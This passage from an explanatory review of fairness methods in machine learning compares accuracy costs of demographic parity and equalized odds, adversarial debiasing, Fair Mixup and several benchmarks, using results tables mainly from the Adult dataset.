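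Errors in a small group reduce overall accuracy less than errors at the same rate in a large one. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 67.3% of people are men, and the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. If a model satisfies parity, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference, 0.197. If all its errors are on women, it is wrong about at least 19.7% of them, and its overall error rate is at least 6.4%. If all its errors are on men, the overall error rate is at least 13.3%.

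The bound is a minimum, and real models may already exceed it. A model that already makes errors might satisfy parity by making different mistakes rather than more of them, though a perfect predictor would have to become less accurate. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network had error rates that added up to 0.275 on Adult, so the bound doesn't prove that parity would make that model less accurate. Similarly, the lender's original decisions are wrong about one of five people in group 0 and two of five in group 1, a sum of 0.6.

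If the lender allows approval rates to differ by 0.1, the minimum sum of the error rates falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Zhao and Gordon also extend the bound to hidden features. If a classifier uses these features, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the total variation distance between the groups' features. That distance equals the best possible adversary's score under LAFTR's formula. If the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and the best adversary would score 0.05, the error rates add up to at least 0.15. When an organisation shares such features, the limit applies to everyone who uses them for a task where the base rates differ by more than that distance.

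A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so none of this applies to that criterion. Enforcing it can still reduce accuracy, but only because real predictors are imperfect.

### What near-parity has cost in practice

To measure how the loss grows, Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers on Adult, with an adversary that took the last hidden layer's output as input. They changed only the fairness weight between runs.

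| Fairness weight | Accuracy | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 84.3% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 83.8% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 79.9% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed about five-sixths of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly reduced the gap further. At that weight, the model had lost about half its accuracy advantage over a model that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be right 75.4% of the time and have no gap. The results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the differences between the smallest weights may be due to chance.

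The accuracy loss also depends on the task. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a new fairness penalty with existing ones, including gap regularisation for demographic parity. The table shows its results for gap regularisation with sex as the protected attribute, averaged over ten runs. ACS is a more recent US census survey, and COMPAS is the dataset about reoffending.

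| Task | Gap in decisions, ordinary training | Gap, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (ACS) | 8.3 points | 0.3 | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Income (ACS) | 10.3 | 1.0 | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 13.2 | 5.8 | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| Income (Adult) | 16.5 | 1.3 | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| "Attractive" (CelebA) | 51.7 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 62.4% |

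The accuracy loss was under one point where the original gap was smallest and almost 16 points where it was largest. On CelebA, unequal base rates explain part of this. Men appear in about 42% of the photographs, but Chuang and Mroueh report that they make up 22.7% of those labelled "attractive". About half of the photographs have that label, so the base rates are roughly 27% for men and 66% for women. Under parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to about 0.4.

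Even so, the bound would allow an accuracy of about 84% on this task if the model were right about every woman and made all its errors on men. The penalised model reached only 62.4%, so unequal base rates did not force most of its errors. The other penalties in the study gave accuracies between 62% and 66%.

Besides lowering accuracy, the demographic parity penalty increased the equality-of-opportunity gap on Adult from 8.4 to 20.2 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the demographic parity gap would have missed the increase.

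### Who bore the cost on Adult

For their equalized odds experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one model with debiasing and one without, and tested both on 16,281 people. They published full counts of correct and incorrect predictions, so readers can see whose predictions changed.

| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners identified | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
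| High earners missed | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners wrongly labelled high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners identified | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% with ordinary training to 84.5% with debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a small effect. But labelling everyone a low earner would be right 76.4% of the time, so debiasing removed about a sixth of the accuracy that ordinary training had gained over that simple rule.

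The debiased model was wrong about 249 more people, 191 of them women, although women made up only a third of the test set. Its accuracy for women was barely higher than the 89.1% it would have achieved by labelling every woman a low earner.

The false positive rates for men and women converged because the rate rose for women and fell for men. The false negative rates became similar almost entirely because the model got worse at identifying high-earning men. It found 222 fewer of them and only two more high-earning women. Philosophers call it *levelling down* when equality comes from making one group worse off without making the other noticeably better off.

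Accuracy counts all errors equally, but whether a changed prediction harms someone depends on how it is used. If a bank offers a credit card to everyone the model labels a high earner, debiasing gives offers to 193 more low-earning women and takes them away from 222 high-earning men and 164 low-earning men. Some of the women may welcome the offer, while others may end up with debts they can't repay. If a tax office used the same label to choose people for inspection, debiasing would lead to more unnecessary inspections of women.

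Debiasing also made the high-earner label much less reliable for women and slightly more reliable for men. With ordinary training, 73% of the women and 75% of the men labelled high earners really were. With debiasing, the figures were 51% for women and 78% for men. Better training couldn't have avoided this gap entirely. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier can't satisfy equalized odds and also be equally reliable in this sense for both groups when their base rates differ.

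But some of the loss may have been avoidable. The debiased model labelled 195 more women as high earners than the ordinary model did, but it correctly identified only two more high-earning women. If the ordinary model's scores were accurate probabilities, nearly half of the women just below its threshold would be high earners. Lowering the threshold to include 195 more women would then probably have found dozens of high earners. Debiasing therefore seems to have made the model worse at distinguishing high-earning women from low-earning ones, which equalized odds does not require. Each model was run only once, so it is hard to know whether this would happen again.

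In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, accuracy also fell more for women than for men at a moderate fairness weight, although the criterion there was demographic parity. Raising the weight from 0 to 5 increased the error rate from 8.0% to about 9.5% for women and from 19.5% to about 20% for men.

### Fair Mixup compared with adversarial debiasing

Chuang and Mroueh drew trade-off curves for Fair Mixup, ordinary training, gap regularisation and adversarial debiasing on three datasets.

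| Dataset | Model | Runs per setting | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Two-layer network | 10 | Fair Mixup best | Fair Mixup slightly better than gap regularisation |
| CelebA, three tasks | ResNet-18 with two added layers | Not stated | Fair Mixup best by a large margin, especially when blending features | Fair Mixup best |
| Jigsaw | Three-layer network on BERT vectors | 10 | Fair Mixup best | Fair Mixup best |

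The Fair Mixup paper repeated the test on Adult with a network a quarter as wide. Fair Mixup was still the best method for demographic parity. For equalized odds, it performed about as well as gap regularisation and had an advantage only when the gap was small.

The evidence favours Fair Mixup on all three datasets, but it does not show how much the method reduces accuracy. Chuang and Mroueh present their results as curves, without a table of values, and they use average precision, which measures only how well a model ranks people. If a model halved everyone's score, its average precision would stay the same, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would reject every applicant. The results therefore provide no figure comparable to the 1.5-point loss of accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

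The comparison may also have disadvantaged adversarial debiasing. Chuang and Mroueh describe their networks, batches and optimiser, but not the adversary's architecture or how its weight changed during training. Both can strongly affect how well the method works. Researchers also tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than the alternatives, even if they don't intend to.

Fair Mixup did less consistently well when Li and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues, and Halevy and colleagues tested it.

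Some large benchmarks that cite the Fair Mixup paper did not test Fair Mixup. Han and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* all cite it as the source of gap regularisation, which Chuang and Mroueh used as a baseline. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation* calls this method GapReg and tests plain mixup separately. The benchmarks' results for gap regularisation and plain mixup are not direct evidence about the path penalty.

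### Independent tests of adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing has had more independent testing, with much of it unfavourable. Han and colleagues compared several in-processing methods on tabular data and images in 27,568 runs. They plotted each model's performance and gap relative to ordinary training so that they could combine datasets. The points for most methods showed a recognisable trade-off between performance and fairness, but those for adversarial debiasing were scattered, which is consistent with its unpredictable response to the fairness weight.

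LAFTR, which also uses an adversary, had the steadiest fairness during training of all the methods in the benchmark. This could be because its adversary gives each group equal weight and its loss has an upper limit, but the benchmark did not test this explanation. But HSIC, a penalty on statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, had the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although it did less well on images.

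The benchmark tested a modified version of Zhang and colleagues' method. Han and colleagues used gradient reversal, which they chose for stability, with fixed fairness weights between 0.2 and 4, so their version had neither the original's projection nor its increasing weight. The results are strong evidence that a common form of adversarial debiasing is hard to control, but weaker evidence that the original is.

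Liu and colleagues found similar instability on Adult. The table gives means and standard deviations, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equality-of-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 ± 0.3% | 16.5 ± 0.9 points | 8.4 ± 3.2 points |
| Gap regularisation for demographic parity | 82.4 ± 0.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

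Adversarial debiasing reduced accuracy by four points and, on average, left the demographic parity gap almost unchanged. The gap varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so some runs were probably much fairer than ordinary training and others less fair. A developer who trained only one model could get either result.

This is the worst result for adversarial debiasing on Adult in any of these studies, but there are reasons for caution. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they attribute the version they tested to Louppe and colleagues, not to Zhang and colleagues. They also used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, number of training rounds and batch size for Adult as Han and colleagues. If those settings suit adversarial training badly, both studies could be affected.

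A broader test by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, was more favourable. They introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, and combined these with different protected attributes to create 136 test cases. For each case, they trained seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits, for 5,440 models in all. The seven methods included adversarial debiasing, which they attribute to Zhang and colleagues, but not Fair Mixup.

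Adversarial debiasing was one of three methods that tended to rank well, though its rank varied a lot and no method was consistently best. It often had a sharp trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. Across all seven methods, results often differed from those of ordinary logistic regression by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no effect.

Simson and colleagues also tried to predict where each method would work from the datasets' properties alone. For most methods, the important properties included how easily the other inputs reveal the protected attribute. This mattered less for adversarial debiasing, even though its adversary exists to detect that information, than the proportions of yes-or-no and whole-number columns. This may be because adversarial training is sensitive to the format and scale of the inputs. If so, preparing the data differently could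 change the results.

The three studies disagree less than they seem to, because a method can rank well across many datasets and still be unreliable on any one of them. FairGround also ranks adversarial debiasing against six other methods that often made little difference.

### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

A fairness method should also outperform an ordinary model tuned with the same effort. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* tested this with NH-Fair, a benchmark that uses seven image datasets. The methods included LAFTR, plain mixup and gap regularisation.

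NH-Fair first trains many ordinary models with different settings. For each group, it records the highest accuracy that any of them achieved. It then selects the ordinary model whose accuracies for the groups are closest to those best values, so the baseline is already a compromise between groups. Next, it sorts each model trained with a fairness method by how its accuracy compares with the baseline:

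- If both groups do better, the model has improved fairness without harm, and the benchmark prefers the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
- If the worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses, the model is a compromise.
- If both groups lose, the benchmark treats the model as undesirable, even if the gap has closed.

On the benchmark, most of the specialised methods did not significantly outperform the tuned baseline when judged on accuracy as well as fairness. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, often improved both. The choice of optimiser and learning rate also clearly affected accuracy and fairness, while network depth and batch size mattered less. A developer working with images could therefore try these simpler changes before adding an adversary or a path penalty.

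Under this no-harm rule, Zhang and colleagues' debiased model would be undesirable because its accuracy fell for both women and men, even though it was designed to equalise error rates. The rule can even make demographic parity impossible. If an ordinary model's error rates for the two groups add up to less than the difference in their base rates, Zhao and Gordon's bound means that any model satisfying parity must be less accurate than the ordinary model for at least one group.

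### Why the measured costs differ

On the Adult dataset alone, adding an adversary lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in one study, 1.5 in another and 4 in a third. The studies differ in too many ways for an average of these figures to represent a typical loss.

**Baseline accuracy** varies between papers. Ordinarily trained models were 84.3% accurate in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, 85.4% in Han and colleagues' benchmark, 85.6% in Liu and colleagues' and 86.0% in Zhang and colleagues'. That 1.7-point range is wider than the 1.5-point loss Zhang and colleagues reported. Han and colleagues report that accuracies on Adult differ by up to 17 points among older papers. A reader who compares an ordinary model from one paper with a debiased model from another could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the accuracy lost to debiasing.

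Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they compared their error rates with those of Beutel and colleagues. Without debiasing, the false positive rate for women was 18.8% in the earlier study and 2.5% in theirs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which adversary worked better.

The papers also split the data differently. Zhao and Gordon tested on 15,060 people and Zhang and colleagues on 16,281. For Adult, Chuang and Mroueh report a split of 60% training, 20% validation and 20% testing in the main text, but 80% training and 20% testing in the appendix, so anyone trying to reproduce the curves would have to guess which is right.

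Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. The NH-Fair paper criticises the benchmark by Han and colleagues for tuning its models too little, which may have left some methods performing well below their best. FairGround compares every method with a logistic regression, even when the fairness method trains a different kind of model, so some of the measured difference may come from the model rather than the fairness term.

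**The performance measure** can change the size of the loss even when the predictions are the same. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, but balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell by 3.0 points, from 77.7% to 74.8%. Balanced accuracy fell further mainly because the debiased model missed many more high earners, who make up less than a quarter of the test set. FairGround uses balanced accuracy, so it would have reported twice the loss.

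All of these measures also depend on the outcome labels. If past discrimination distorted the labels, a model that corrected for it would appear less accurate. Using several performance measures, as Han and colleagues did, would not fix this.
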